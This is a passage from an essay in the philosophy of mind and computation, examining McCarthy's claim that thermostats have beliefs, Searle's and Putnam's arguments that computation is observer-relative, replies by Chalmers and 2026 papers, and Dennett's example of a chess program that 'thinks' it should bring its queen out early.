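He adds one goal, that the room should be OK. The account meets his criteria fairly well. The thermostat has only one of the beliefs at a time, so they can't conflict. They come from observation and lead to action that serves the goal, though there is no reasoning to assess.

McCarthy ascribes no other beliefs to the thermostat, which has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. He also sees no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" "is a part of our language, not its". His claim is therefore narrower than it sounds, since most people would assume that anyone who believes the room is too cold has some idea of what a room is.

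When it was too hot upstairs in his own house, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, the system had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. The mental words helped him separate a false belief from a failed action, but a plumber could have listed the same possible faults without them: a bad reading upstairs, a bad reading at the furnace or a stuck valve.

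He also asks whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would like to say that it does, since this might help somebody fix it. His "excuse" is that we are entitled to think of the object as a broken temperature control system and not just as a collection of parts. Ascribing knowledge to the thermostat then depends on what it is for, and Searle thinks people assign all such functions.

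### The hunk of metal on the wall

In his answer to the systems reply, Searle attacks McCarthy's statement that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and that having beliefs seems typical of "most machines capable of problem solving performance". Searle argues that if AI is to be part of psychology, it has to say what distinguishes minds from everything else, and that this difference can't depend on the observer, or people would be free to treat hurricanes as mental. He takes McCarthy to mean that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children, and that most of the other machines in the room do too, including the telephone and the light switch.

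Searle asks the reader to think hard for one minute about what a real belief would involve. It would have a direction of fit, which means roughly that a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is something the world is supposed to match. It could also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational. He concludes that the thermostat "is not a candidate". If it did have beliefs, he argues, then "the mind is everywhere", and AI could never explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

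Four years later, in his BBC radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) called McCarthy's statement his favorite in "the literature of exaggerated claims". He said he had once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three, namely that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle admired his courage, promised a simple and decisive refutation, and then repeated his Chinese room argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

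This doesn't refute McCarthy, because an ordinary thermostat doesn't run a program. It has a strip of metal whose shape depends on the temperature, and McCarthy ascribes beliefs to it because of what its states respond to and what they lead to. Searle says in the lecture that causal connections with the world are irrelevant unless some mind represents them, but that is the point they disagree about. He was more open about assuming this in 1980, when he wrote that he would assert "without argument" that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that any theory that denies this is false.

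A theory of belief has to start from clear cases, and by McCarthy's own standard, a good account of a machine's beliefs agrees with our ideas of what it would believe. If most people think a thermostat believes nothing, his standard seems to count against him. He could reply that people do attribute beliefs to their thermostats. But Searle says they are speaking figuratively, and McCarthy's standard gives us no way to decide who is right.

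Searle's conclusion that the mind would be everywhere is less convincing. It assumes that anything with a belief has a mind, and McCarthy avoids this assumption by ascribing mental qualities separately. He could say that people differ from thermostats because they have countless beliefs, draw inferences from them, and have beliefs about their beliefs. Searle's list of what beliefs can be like is also too demanding, because he thinks dogs have mental states, yet it is hard to imagine a dog holding a belief dogmatically.

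### The candle and the light switch

In his published reply, McCarthy denies holding the "pantheistic" view that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He says belief "may usefully be ascribed" to a system only when ascribing beliefs that satisfy his criteria is the best way to express what somebody knows about it. Thermostats sometimes meet this condition. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. Even a child who knows nothing about metal strips can predict what will happen, because the child already knows what fooling someone is.

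McCarthy's 1979 criteria exclude stones. In a note, he adds that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complicated than thermostats. But the criteria don't obviously exclude a light switch. We could say that a switch in the "on" position believes somebody wants light, and that its goal is for people to have the light they want. These beliefs are consistent, come from outside the switch and lead to suitable action. The preference for fewer beliefs doesn't rule them out either, because a switch, unlike a stone, does something that they explain.

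The added condition in the reply therefore excludes the light switch. Nobody's knowledge of light switches is best expressed in terms of belief, since "up is on" covers it. But the same condition excludes the thermostat when a heating engineer is talking and includes it when a parent is talking to a child. This looks very much like leaving the matter to the eye of the beholder, which Searle complained about. Whether the description is worth using depends on the speaker, although whether the furnace goes off or stays on is not a matter of opinion. The reply doesn't answer Searle's question of whether the thermostat has beliefs at all.

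The candle is a better example than McCarthy's brief treatment suggests, because it involves a mistake. Nothing has gone wrong physically, since the strip is hot and bends as a hot strip should. We can say that the thermostat is wrong only if its state is supposed to be about the room. We could instead say that it has beliefs about its own strip and wants the strip to be neither too hot nor too cold. This explains the same behavior with the same number of beliefs, but the thermostat is no longer mistaken, because the strip really is too hot.

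McCarthy (1986) later used his comparison with cryptograms against Searle, noting that a simple substitution cipher has only one solution once the message reaches about twenty letters. The comparison does not help here, because a thermostat with only three states is like a very short message. If the machine believes only what all the good accounts agree on, the thermostat has no beliefs about the room unless something favors the room over the strip. The obvious candidate is that engineers designed thermostats to control rooms. That would give the thermostat's state a derived meaning, which is more than Searle allows when he treats "the thermostat perceives" as mere metaphor, but much less than a belief the thermostat has regardless of what anyone wanted it for.

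McCarthy also compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need numbers if we only dealt with empty sets and sets with one member, but we still include 0 and 1 in the number system. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the thermostat example is too simple to take seriously, but it isn't evidence that thermostats have beliefs. Mathematicians include 0 and 1 because they obey the same laws of arithmetic as 7 and 12. A thermostat obeys one law of belief, that a believer does what it thinks will achieve its goals, but it doesn't draw inferences, weigh evidence or make assertions, so the laws about those don't apply to it.

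### When the physics is fully known

The belief description adds very little for the thermostat itself, as McCarthy admits when he calls the benefit "modest", but it is more general than a description of the mechanism. Whether a thermostat has a metal strip or an electronic sensor, "it believes the room is too cold" describes its state and lets us predict the same signal to the furnace. "It reads too cold" would do this equally well without mentioning belief.

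McCarthy also gives a more interesting example, in which the physics is known. The game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, takes place on a grid of cells, each either 0 or 1. At each step a 0 becomes a 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbors are 1s, a 1 stays a 1 if two or three of its neighbors are 1s, and every other cell becomes or remains 0. Conway and the programmer Bill Gosper showed that patterns in this world can act as computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagines such patterns as robots that compete and cooperate, and supposes that each knows the rule and the exact starting state of the whole grid.

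Even these robots can't calculate what their neighbors will do next, because their simulations run more slowly than the world they simulate. No shortcut could work in every case, because someone could build a robot that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. McCarthy concludes that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others, though he admits that he has no idea how to prove it.

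This is a strong argument that talk of beliefs can still be useful to someone with complete knowledge of the physics. Searle argues the opposite about a robot that behaves just like a person. He says we would naturally credit it with mental states, but would stop once we could account for its behavior without them, especially if we knew it ran a program. If "account for" means being able to explain each step in principle, McCarthy's robots can do this for their neighbors and would still be foolish to stop talking about beliefs. But they need such talk because they lack the time to work through each step. A weather forecaster who can't track every molecule has to talk about fronts and pressure, and that need doesn't show whether fronts and pressure resemble anything in a mind.

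### Literal truth or convenience

In 1979 McCarthy wrote that ascribing beliefs to machines is "sometimes correct", not merely convenient. He called the thermostat's beliefs legitimate, though he admitted that they were hardly useful. On his account, "the thermostat believes the room is too cold" is true or false within a rough theory that ascribes beliefs to the thermostat, and whether to adopt that theory is a separate question. He would say the same of people, and he thinks that ascribing beliefs to them is perhaps never "logically required" either. He acknowledged that his view is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

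But his own condition for calling such a statement legitimate was that it express the same information about the machine as about a person. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a sweater or complain, and to change her mind if a thermometer shows that she has a fever. Only something like the complaint applies to the thermostat. If "the same information" includes all of these expectations, ascribing the belief to a thermostat does not meet his condition.

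McCarthy later moved towards a weaker condition. In *Themes from John Searle*, McCarthy (1987) adopts the term "weak mental qualities" in response to vigorous objections, especially Searle's. These are internal states that correlate with behavior in *some* of the ways that a person's mental states do. A thermostat clearly has some, and Searle has no reason to deny it. McCarthy did not concede that people have something of another kind, and his notes end with the remark that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities "isn't clear to me". He may be right that there is no sharp line, but the thermostat example doesn't establish that. He would also need intermediate cases and an argument that nothing new appears between the thermostat and a person.

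In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) tries to say which mental descriptions of machines are acceptable. He defends anthropomorphism when it conveys something that "cannot as conveniently be said some other way". His example is a warning in the instructions for an electric blanket that a control placed on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. McCarthy says the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. He is more careful about a cash machine that won't pay out. He says we needn't ascribe to it the thought that the account is empty, but its designers made it act as if it had that thought, and the customer should treat it accordingly. His example of bad anthropomorphism is shouting "This terminal hates me!" and hitting the terminal.

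These examples differ in what they lead us to expect. Convenience can't separate them, because "it hates me" is very convenient to say. Moving the blanket control off the window sill will help its owner sleep better, but someone who really thought the terminal hated him would expect it to work for a colleague, and would probably be wrong.

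## A wall and a logic gate that fit more than one program

Unlike McCarthy's thermostat, a computer runs a program, or so both sides assumed when they argued about the Chinese room. Searle claimed that symbols and rules can't produce understanding, but he didn't doubt that the machine really contained them. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he decided that this had been a mistake and that he should have seen it sooner. He had already held that people give a machine's symbols their meaning, and he now added that without people the machine has no symbols at all.

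### Symbols are not in the physics

Searle separates the question of whether the brain is a digital computer from two questions he finds easy. He says the mind isn't a program, because of the Chinese room. He also says a computer could certainly simulate a brain, but it can simulate the weather and the New York stock market too. Someone might accept both answers and still believe that the brain works by rearranging sentences in an inner code, leaving others to explain how the sentences get their meaning. Searle thought a fairly large number of people held this view.

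His first premise is that the standard definition of computation, which comes from Turing, is stated only in terms of symbols. There are no literal 0s and 1s inside a computer, so people check whether something is a computer by looking for parts they could *count as* 0s and 1s. These parts could be almost anything. The philosopher Ned Block describes logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls a gate open. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggests training a group of pigeons to peck as a Turing machine.

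The next premise is that symbols are not a physical kind. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it can't be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. The 0s in a laptop and the 0s in a flock of pigeons need not share any physical effect. They are 0s only because somebody treats them as 0s. Searle concludes that computation "is not discovered in the physics, it is assigned to it". Nobody could discover that a brain is a digital computer in the way people discovered that green leaves carry out photosynthesis. He objects that the claim about the brain has no clear sense, not that it is false, and says we might as well ask whether the brain is a book.

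Searle accepts that laptops compute, but he says that the users of commercial computers do the interpreting. On his view, a laptop runs a word processor much as a sheet of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. He also allows that we could discover a pattern of events in somebody's brain with exactly the form of a text-editing program. He says the pattern would not be *functioning* as a program, just as a chair-shaped rock that nobody uses is not functioning as a chair.

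The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Many things can't be defined in the vocabulary of physics even though nobody assigned them. Preston points out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that birds flew in V-formations long before there were people to watch them or alphabets with a V. Searle's own example of a discovered fact is that hearts pump blood, and "pump" isn't a term of physics either. Endicott's complaint about the word "intrinsic" applies here, because "not intrinsic to physics" means in the premise that physics can't define symbols, but in the conclusion that symbols don't exist without us.

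Searle gives two more reasons for this step. First, if a computer is anything with parts we could count as 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer and runs every program. Second, even if a stricter definition avoids that result, somebody still has to choose the labels.

### A rock that goes A, B, A, B

Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs. He doesn't explain how to find the pattern, but Hilary Putnam had described a way two years earlier, in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Bishop and Nasuto point out in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) that Putnam was attacking a view he had done more than any other philosopher to establish in the 1960s, that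 mental states are computational states.

To specify a finite automaton, we list its states and say which state follows which. Some automata also take inputs and give outputs. According to Putnam, every ordinary object that is open to its surroundings runs every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs.

Take an automaton with just two states, in which A leads to B and B leads to A. A blinking warning light is a good example. Now put a rock on a window sill for four minutes. Light, heat and the pull of other objects act on it all the time, so its exact physical state is never the same twice. Call the conditions it passes through in the first minute p1, those in the second p2, and so on. Then define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4":

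| Minute | Physical state of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | A |
| 2 | p2 | B |
| 3 | p3 | A |
| 4 | p4 | B |

Whenever the rock was in A, it went on to B, and whenever it was in B and the run continued, it went on to A. The laws of physics, together with what reached the rock from outside, caused each change. The same method gives A, A, B, B if we group the states differently, and a run of any length if we divide the time into shorter intervals. It works because the states never repeat. If p1 and p2 had been the same state, that state would have had to be both A and B.

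A rock doesn't take keystrokes or show text on a screen, so it can't match WordStar's inputs and outputs. But Putnam concluded that when something does have the right inputs and outputs, we can always group its inner states to fit any inner organization that would produce the same behavior. Saying that something has a certain organization then means only that it behaves as if it did. This undermined his old theory, which was supposed to improve on behaviorism by accounting for what goes on inside.

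David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the grouping covers only what happened during those four minutes, while a program also determines what would have happened otherwise. A computer running WordStar shows "cat" when someone types "cat", but it would also have shown "dog" if they had typed that instead. If a cloud had passed over the rock in the second minute, the rock would have been in a state that belongs to neither group, and we would have no reason to expect A to follow, whereas a warning light would have kept blinking.

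Chalmers saw that this requirement was still too weak. Imagine that the rock contains a clock, meaning anything that reliably goes through new states whatever the weather, and a pointer that stays wherever somebody sets it. Take an automaton with a third state, C, which also leads to A. The pointer was on the left throughout, but we can assign labels for the right-hand position too:

| Pointer | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
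|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (actual) | A | B | A | B |
| Right (not actual) | C | A | B | A |

The rock was never in C, but if it had been, with its pointer on the right in the first minute, it would have gone on to A, as the automaton requires. A rock with a clock and a pointer therefore satisfies the automaton's rules even for transitions that never happen, and with enough pointer positions it can do this for any automaton without inputs.

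Chalmers's remedy was to require that an object match a program part by part. A running program's state consists of many separate items, such as the bits in a computer's memory, and the program's rules specify how each item depends on others. Each item must correspond to its own part of the object, the parts must be able to vary separately, and the object must respond correctly to every combination of them. A hundred bits have about 10^30 combinations. A computer's memory meets this requirement because engineers built it to do so. The groupings for the rock treat the rock as a single part, and there is no reason to think anybody could find a hundred regions of Searle's wall that would affect one another in the right way.

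This rules out WordStar in the wall, but it doesn't settle everything about what an object computes or what its states mean. Every object still runs some automaton, even if only one with a single state. A computer that runs WordStar also runs many simpler automata, so the question of what it computes can have several true answers. Chalmers's conditions also concern only the form of a program. If its names were replaced by codes, the restaurant script could be about a barber's shop. We could use his conditions to establish that a machine really runs the script and still not know whether G12 is food or a haircut.

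Searle had expected this kind of repair. He wrote that tightening the definition of computation could probably block the result, for instance by requiring causal relations among the program's states. In his 1992 book he added that the causal structure would have to support claims about what would have happened under other conditions. He thought this did not solve the problem, because a person still has to interpret the states as symbols.

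### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit that combines two signals into one. Bishop and Nasuto use a gate to show that labels matter even where nobody has grouped anything strangely. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and otherwise 0 volts. The first three columns below give the voltages, and the last two translate them into 0s and 1s in two ways:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading if 5 volts counts as 1 | Reading if 0 volts counts as 1 |
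|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first reading, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. On the second, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Engineers call the two conventions positive and negative logic.

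Chalmers's conditions don't help us choose between reading the gate as AND and reading it as OR. On either reading, the inputs are separate parts that vary separately, and the gate responds correctly to all four combinations. If we swap the 0 and 1 labels throughout a computer, every AND becomes an OR and vice versa, and an eight-bit memory cell that held the number 5 now holds 250.

A full adder, however, still adds whether we count high or low voltage as 1. This circuit adds three binary digits and gives the total as a two-digit binary number. Suppose two inputs are high and one is low. If high counts as 1, the total is two, or 10 in binary, so the outputs should be high and low. If low counts as 1, the total is one, or 01, so the outputs should again be high and low. The same holds for the other combinations. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that more complex systems allow fewer consistent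 readings, but say that what a system computes still depends on what values we assign to its voltages.

The gate supports Searle's claim about labels, since nothing in the circuit makes 5 volts a 1. But he also says that 0s and 1s have no causal powers, because they exist only in the eyes of the beholder, and that a program therefore has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He admits that we seem to give causal explanations that mention programs. When he presses a key and gets a certain result, he can explain it by saying that the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs. In his view, this explanation only identifies a pattern and refers to what the programmer intended. He compares it to saying that a book has no long passages about a bunch of brothers because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

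The comparison with a novel is misleading because a novel doesn't respond to anything, whereas a machine running vi would have done something different if he had pressed another key, even if everybody had forgotten who wrote the program. The label "1" has no effect on the circuit, as he says. The circuit's behavior depends on the difference between high and low voltage, and a program written for the machine specifies which differences lead to which.

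### An assignment made in the past

Preston thinks Searle was right about something important but gave it the wrong name. Whether a device is computing depends on what its designers did, not on whether anyone is observing it or what people now think about it. The designers must have assigned each binary digit to a kind of electrical state and kept to the assignment. Once they have done this, there is an objective answer to whether the object is a computer and what it computes.

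Preston compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on whether a central bank gave such pieces that status in the past. If two countries used the same design, a single piece of paper could be worth one dollar in one and five pounds in the other. Similarly, one company might sell our gate as an AND gate while another sells an identical part as an OR gate. A customer who misreads the label doesn't change which kind of gate it is.

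This is an improvement because it keeps the dependence on people without suggesting that anyone can change the facts by changing their mind. It also preserves Searle's main conclusion. Preston says that in physics, chemistry and biology, no property of an object depends on someone first labelling its states, so computation isn't an intrinsic property of machines. He thinks that if scientists come to say that cells or brains compute, they will have extended the concept rather than discovered a new instance of it.

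His account suits the gate better than it suits a neural network. The network's engineers assigned voltages to digits and digits to numbers, but they didn't assign any meaning to the patterns of numbers that training later produced.

Preston quotes Endicott's objection that "some treatments may be correct". Endicott argues that treating something as a 1 doesn't mean we could equally well treat it as anything else. For example, it is correct to treat the people at a philosophy symposium as adults and not as children. Preston replies that this misses the point, because the choice between the two voltages is arbitrary in a way that the choice between adults and children isn't. There are limits on what can serve as a 0 or a 1, but within those limits it doesn't matter which assignment we make.

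Both seem to be right, but about different choices. Before we label anything, we have to treat 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts as the same signal, which is correct because the gate responds to them in the same way. We then choose a label for that signal, and nothing could make it correct to call 5 volts "1".

White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, agrees that one object can run two programs under two descriptions. He compares this to Aristotle's remark that a doctor who builds a house does so as a housebuilder and not as a doctor. But he argues that needing particular concepts to describe something doesn't make it depend on an observer. Physicists choose to describe an ice cube by its temperature and pressure, rather than the position of every molecule, because they need that description to state the laws by which it melts. The ice cube melts whether or not anyone has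 chosen that description. He quotes two physicists who mock the alternative view, on which an ice cube would melt "when I become sufficiently ignorant of it".

DNA is closer to the logic gate than to the wall, and it shows that a code can be arbitrary without anybody having chosen it. Cells read DNA in groups of three chemical units, and most of these triplets stand for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. White notes that nothing about a particular triplet requires it to stand for a particular amino acid. But once some scheme became established by accident, there were good reasons for it to persist, since shared machinery makes it easier to produce viable variants.

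That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an arbitrary connection always needs a person to make it, but it doesn't settle the case of the gate. The cell's machinery connects each triplet to a specific amino acid, and we would make false predictions if we got the connections wrong. We can switch the gate's labels without making any false predictions, because nothing in the gate connects 5 volts to 1 rather than 0.

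### Beethoven or the stock market

The argument returned in a new form in March 2026, when Alexander Lerchner set out to prove in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that no program could ever make a machine conscious (Lerchner, 2026). Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says his findings don't reflect the company's views (PPC Land, 2026). PPC Land counted more than 28,000 downloads of the paper within six weeks.

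Lerchner begins with the usual account of what it takes to run a program. Suppose physics takes a machine from state p to state p′, and the program's rules lead from A to A′. The machine runs that step of the program if there is a mapping f such that:

```
f(p) = A   and   f(p′) = A′
```

For the rock, f paired p1 with A and p2 with B. Lerchner argues that this mapping must be in the mind of somebody who already has the concepts that the program's states stand for, because the machine contains only the physical states. He calls this person the mapmaker because "observer" sounds too passive for the work involved.

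Lerchner distinguishes the mapmaker's work from what circuits do by themselves. A transistor can settle at 5 volts without any help, but somebody has to decide that all the slightly different conditions near 5 volts count as one symbol from a fixed set. He calls this alphabetization. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts has physical effects in the circuit but may make no difference to the program. Lerchner concludes that experience can't be a product of computation, because computation needs a mapmaker and a mapmaker needs to have had experiences.

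His main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the key used to decode it, the sequence can be the melody of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices, or noise. Nothing in the voltages makes one key more correct than another.

The stock prices are a fair example, but the backwards melody is not. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat, so the device might go to 5 volts three times and then to 3 volts. Any prices we assign to these voltages will give one price three times and then a different one. The reversed melody starts with the E flat, so no mapping that gives each voltage a single note can produce it. Reading the record backwards doesn't help, because the mapping has to keep the states in the order in which they occurred. A mapping could produce the reversed melody only if the device never repeated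 a state, in which case the example would be the same as Putnam's rock.

Lerchner's example also shares the rock's main weakness, which is that we can learn very little about a machine from a single run. A music player and a stock ticker might happen to go through the same voltages during one run, but they would respond differently to a new input. The philosopher Shuqin Ma and the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai make this objection in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026). They grant that one sequence of states fits many descriptions, but reply that a real computing mechanism is an organized set of *possible* sequences, and that this rules out most of the descriptions.

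They accept everything Lerchner says about labels. Their complaint is that he treats three different choices as if they were all labelling. They call these choices tiers, and we can illustrate them with the gate:

| Tier | What someone chooses | For the gate | Can the choice be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Labels | Calling 5 volts "1" | No |
| (ii) | Boundaries, variables and tests | Treating two input wires and an output wire as the system, and testing it by setting the input voltages | Yes, if the resulting predictions fail |
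| (iii) | The level of detail | Grouping together voltages that have the same effect | Yes, because the gate's behavior fixes the answer once the choices at tier (ii) are made |

Somebody who calls 5 volts "0" predicts the same output voltages as everyone else. But somebody who draws the line between low and high at 4.9 volts, when the gate switches at 2.5, will wrongly expect a 4-volt input to act as a low one. Ma and Kanai conclude that people impose the labels but only describe the causal organization, which would exist even if nobody described it. Similarly, swapping the names of the axes on a graph doesn't change a triangle's angles.

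They don't claim that causal organization is enough for consciousness, and they require more of it than many simple devices have. The parts of the system must affect one another, and the system must respond in characteristic ways when somebody interferes with them. A metal strip like the one in McCarthy's thermostat bends in the heat whatever anyone calls it, but it fails their test because, at that level of description, it has only one changing quantity and nothing for that quantity to interact with. A table that lists the right output for every input also fails.

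Ma and Kanai also concede, about tier (ii), that nothing inside a system picks out its boundary or the variables scientists should measure. They claim only that once somebody has chosen and tested these, the system's behavior determines the right level of detail. Even then, somebody has to choose a criterion for "right", and they acknowledge that different criteria can select different levels in the same system.

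Bishop and Nasuto are replying to a paper in which Kanai sums up his position as "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They agree that a machine's causal organization is a physical fact, however anyone describes it. But calling that organization the *right* one puts the machine in a class with other machines, and they argue that somebody has to decide which features count for membership. The physical facts don't settle what the machine's states are, where the system ends, or which physical changes are steps in the computation.

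The point about classes proves too much as an objection to Ma and Kanai. Storms also form a class, and meteorologists have to decide what counts as one, but storms don't depend on meteorologists. Bishop and Nasuto hold that consciousness requires a certain kind of living organization, which is also a class. If a class were observer-dependent because someone has to draw its boundary, their own theory would fail for the same reason.

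The case for observer-relative meaning is stronger when it concerns a machine's states. Philosophers sometimes discuss a gate that works with three levels, say 0, 5 and 10 volts. It gives 10 if both inputs are 10, 0 if both are 0, and 5 otherwise. If we count 10 as 1 and both lower levels as 0, the gate computes AND. If we count 0 as 0 and both higher levels as 1, it computes OR. The two readings group the middle level differently, so they differ by more than a swap of names, and both correctly predict what the gate does.

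So we can't determine from causal organization alone which of the two functions is *the* function of the gate. Both descriptions are true, and each leaves out a distinction that the gate makes between its three levels. An observer who prefers one chooses what to describe but doesn't create the function. Bishop and Nasuto show that a machine may have no single computation that is its own, but not that all its computations depend on an observer.

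### Two smoke detectors

The three 2026 papers are mainly about consciousness, and they establish something rather different about meaning. Suppose we connect one input of the original two-level gate to a smoke detector in the kitchen and the other to a smoke detector in the hall. Each detector puts out 5 volts when there is smoke and 0 volts when the air is clear. The gate's output goes to an alarm, which sounds at 5 volts.

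If 5 volts counts as 1, the gate computes AND, and we can say that the alarm sounds when there is smoke in the kitchen *and* smoke in the hall. If 0 volts counts as 1, the gate computes OR, and we can say that the alarm stays silent when the kitchen is clear *or* the hall is clear. Both descriptions state the same rule. Switching the labels changes the function's name but not which voltage goes with smoke. If a state can get its meaning from its connection with something outside the machine, the choice between AND and OR does not change that meaning.

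Searle would deny that the connection gives the detector's state any meaning without people to interpret it, as he did with the robot with a camera. But he would need his earlier arguments for this, because a connection with smoke might be found in the physics even though 0s and 1s can't be.

Lerchner concedes more, agreeing that sensors and motors solve the "referential aspect" of how symbols get their meaning, since they connect a machine's symbols with things outside it. On reference, he is closer to the people who defended the robot than to Searle. But he denies that such a machine has any experience of what its symbols refer to. In his view, a system that has never experienced red can have a cluster of data about red things but not the concept of red. He may be right that one kind of understanding needs experience, and the question is interesting because some blind people know a great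 deal about color. But he includes this requirement in his definition of a concept, so his argument about the mapmaker can't also be a reason to accept it.

Ma and Kanai show that a machine has states that meaning could belong to, because those states differ in their causes and effects whatever we call them. They don't show that these states are about anything. Their test deliberately ignores labels, and two machines with the same internal organization could be connected to smoke in one building and steam in another. They leave open whether a machine's purpose or its relations with the environment help determine what it computes.

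Bishop and Nasuto say that there is no fact about what a program is doing apart from how people use the machine. Bishop has described connecting a chess program to a strip of colored lights in an art installation, with each lamp showing the value of the piece on one square. Their claim is plausible for the outputs, which are moves when people use the program to play chess and decoration when they use it to run the lights. It is less plausible for the whole process, since the program would still be picking out legal positions in the art gallery even if nobody there knew the rules of chess.

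Bishop and Nasuto also think that meaning that doesn't depend on interpreters comes from an animal's need to keep itself alive. Its hunger matters to it because of that need, and a robot has nothing comparable at stake. As evidence they cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with a culture of living rat neurons. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the researchers saw no sign of understanding or independent agency. This shows that living tissue isn't enough, but it can't show that metabolism is what was missing, because the culture also lacked the organization of a rat's brain. We also can't tell what a state is about from the fact that it matters to an animal. Hunger, for example, could be about food or about an empty stomach.

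The smoke detectors raise the same question as the candle under McCarthy's thermostat. When steam from a shower sets one off, people call it a false alarm, but it is false only if the detector's state is about smoke rather than small particles of any kind. We can't determine which from the voltages or the wiring. We might be able to determine it from the detector's purpose, and a similar appeal to purpose would have to explain why a vending machine built for one country's coins can make a mistake in another country.

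## A chess program said to think it should bring its queen out early

We can predict what a computer will do without settling what its voltages mean. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The queen is the strongest piece, and a player who brings it out in the first few moves often wastes the next few saving it from weaker pieces. The remark was therefore useful to anyone about to play the rival program, because they could usually expect to chase its queen around the board.

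According to Dennett, however, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from what the program did with the many other things it represented explicitly. If so, we can describe a machine accurately by ascribing a belief to it even if none of its states has that belief's meaning. SAM was the reverse case, because its programmers put ANGRY into the restaurant script, a name that suggested more than the program could do. Replacing suggestive names with codes, as McDermott advised, wouldn't affect the designer's remark, which is based on how the program plays.

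### Where the habit could come from

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines several programs that would fit the remark. One has a rule that, in certain conditions, it should adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. The code needn't mention the queen, but the running program will build a symbol that means "bring out the queen". Dennett presumably had a different case in mind, but the example shows that we have to check the running program as well as its code before we say that no state carries the attributed meaning.

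In another version, the program evaluates its weakest pieces' moves first and gets to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. This should keep the queen from coming out early. But the programmer designed the scoring for later stages of the game, and it rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. The other pieces' moves all score badly, so the program gets to the queen much too soon.

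The habit could even depend on the opponents. Suppose the program uses poor tactics for controlling the center of the board, and good opponents respond in a way that leaves only the queen to protect its knights. Cummins says that the early queen move is then really the opponent's goal. He compares the program to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy", which lead to his house only if the streets and the car are where they should be.

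These programs might all behave alike against good opponents. But if a beginner leaves the knights alone, the program with poor tactics would keep its queen on its starting square, while the one that rewards aggression would still bring it out. So saying that a program "thinks it should get its queen out early" may describe its usual games accurately but be misleading about unusual ones.

Cummins denies that a chess program believes it should bring its queen out early, even if it contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer believed this, but the program just carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band "carries out" the rule that it should stretch when pulled. Cummins thinks a belief has to be available for reasoning and open to evidence. The program can use its representations of the pieces' positions as premises and revise them when a piece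 moves, but it can't do either with the instruction.

If a person thought she should bring her queen out early, we could reasonably expect her to be able to say why, make an exception, or change her mind after losing ten games. The program will keep bringing its queen out early even after losing a thousand. This would hardly have surprised the designer, because the remark described one habit and didn't imply the other things that usually come with a belief.

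### Predicting one move

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, and we can apply all three to a single chess move. Suppose each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares, and the program, playing White, moves next. It has 29 legal moves, four of them with the queen.

From the *physical stance*, we would measure the electrical state of every component and use the laws of physics to calculate what will appear on the screen. This would work even if a chip were faulty, but nobody could do it in practice.

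From the *design stance*, we ignore the physics and assume that the machine works as its designers intended. Someone with the listing of Cummins's aggressive program could work through it by hand. The moves with pawns, knights and bishops score too low, so the program then scores queen moves. The best might be moving the queen to h5, on the edge of the board, where it attacks an undefended pawn. Predicting the move this way takes patience, and a faulty chip could make the prediction wrong.

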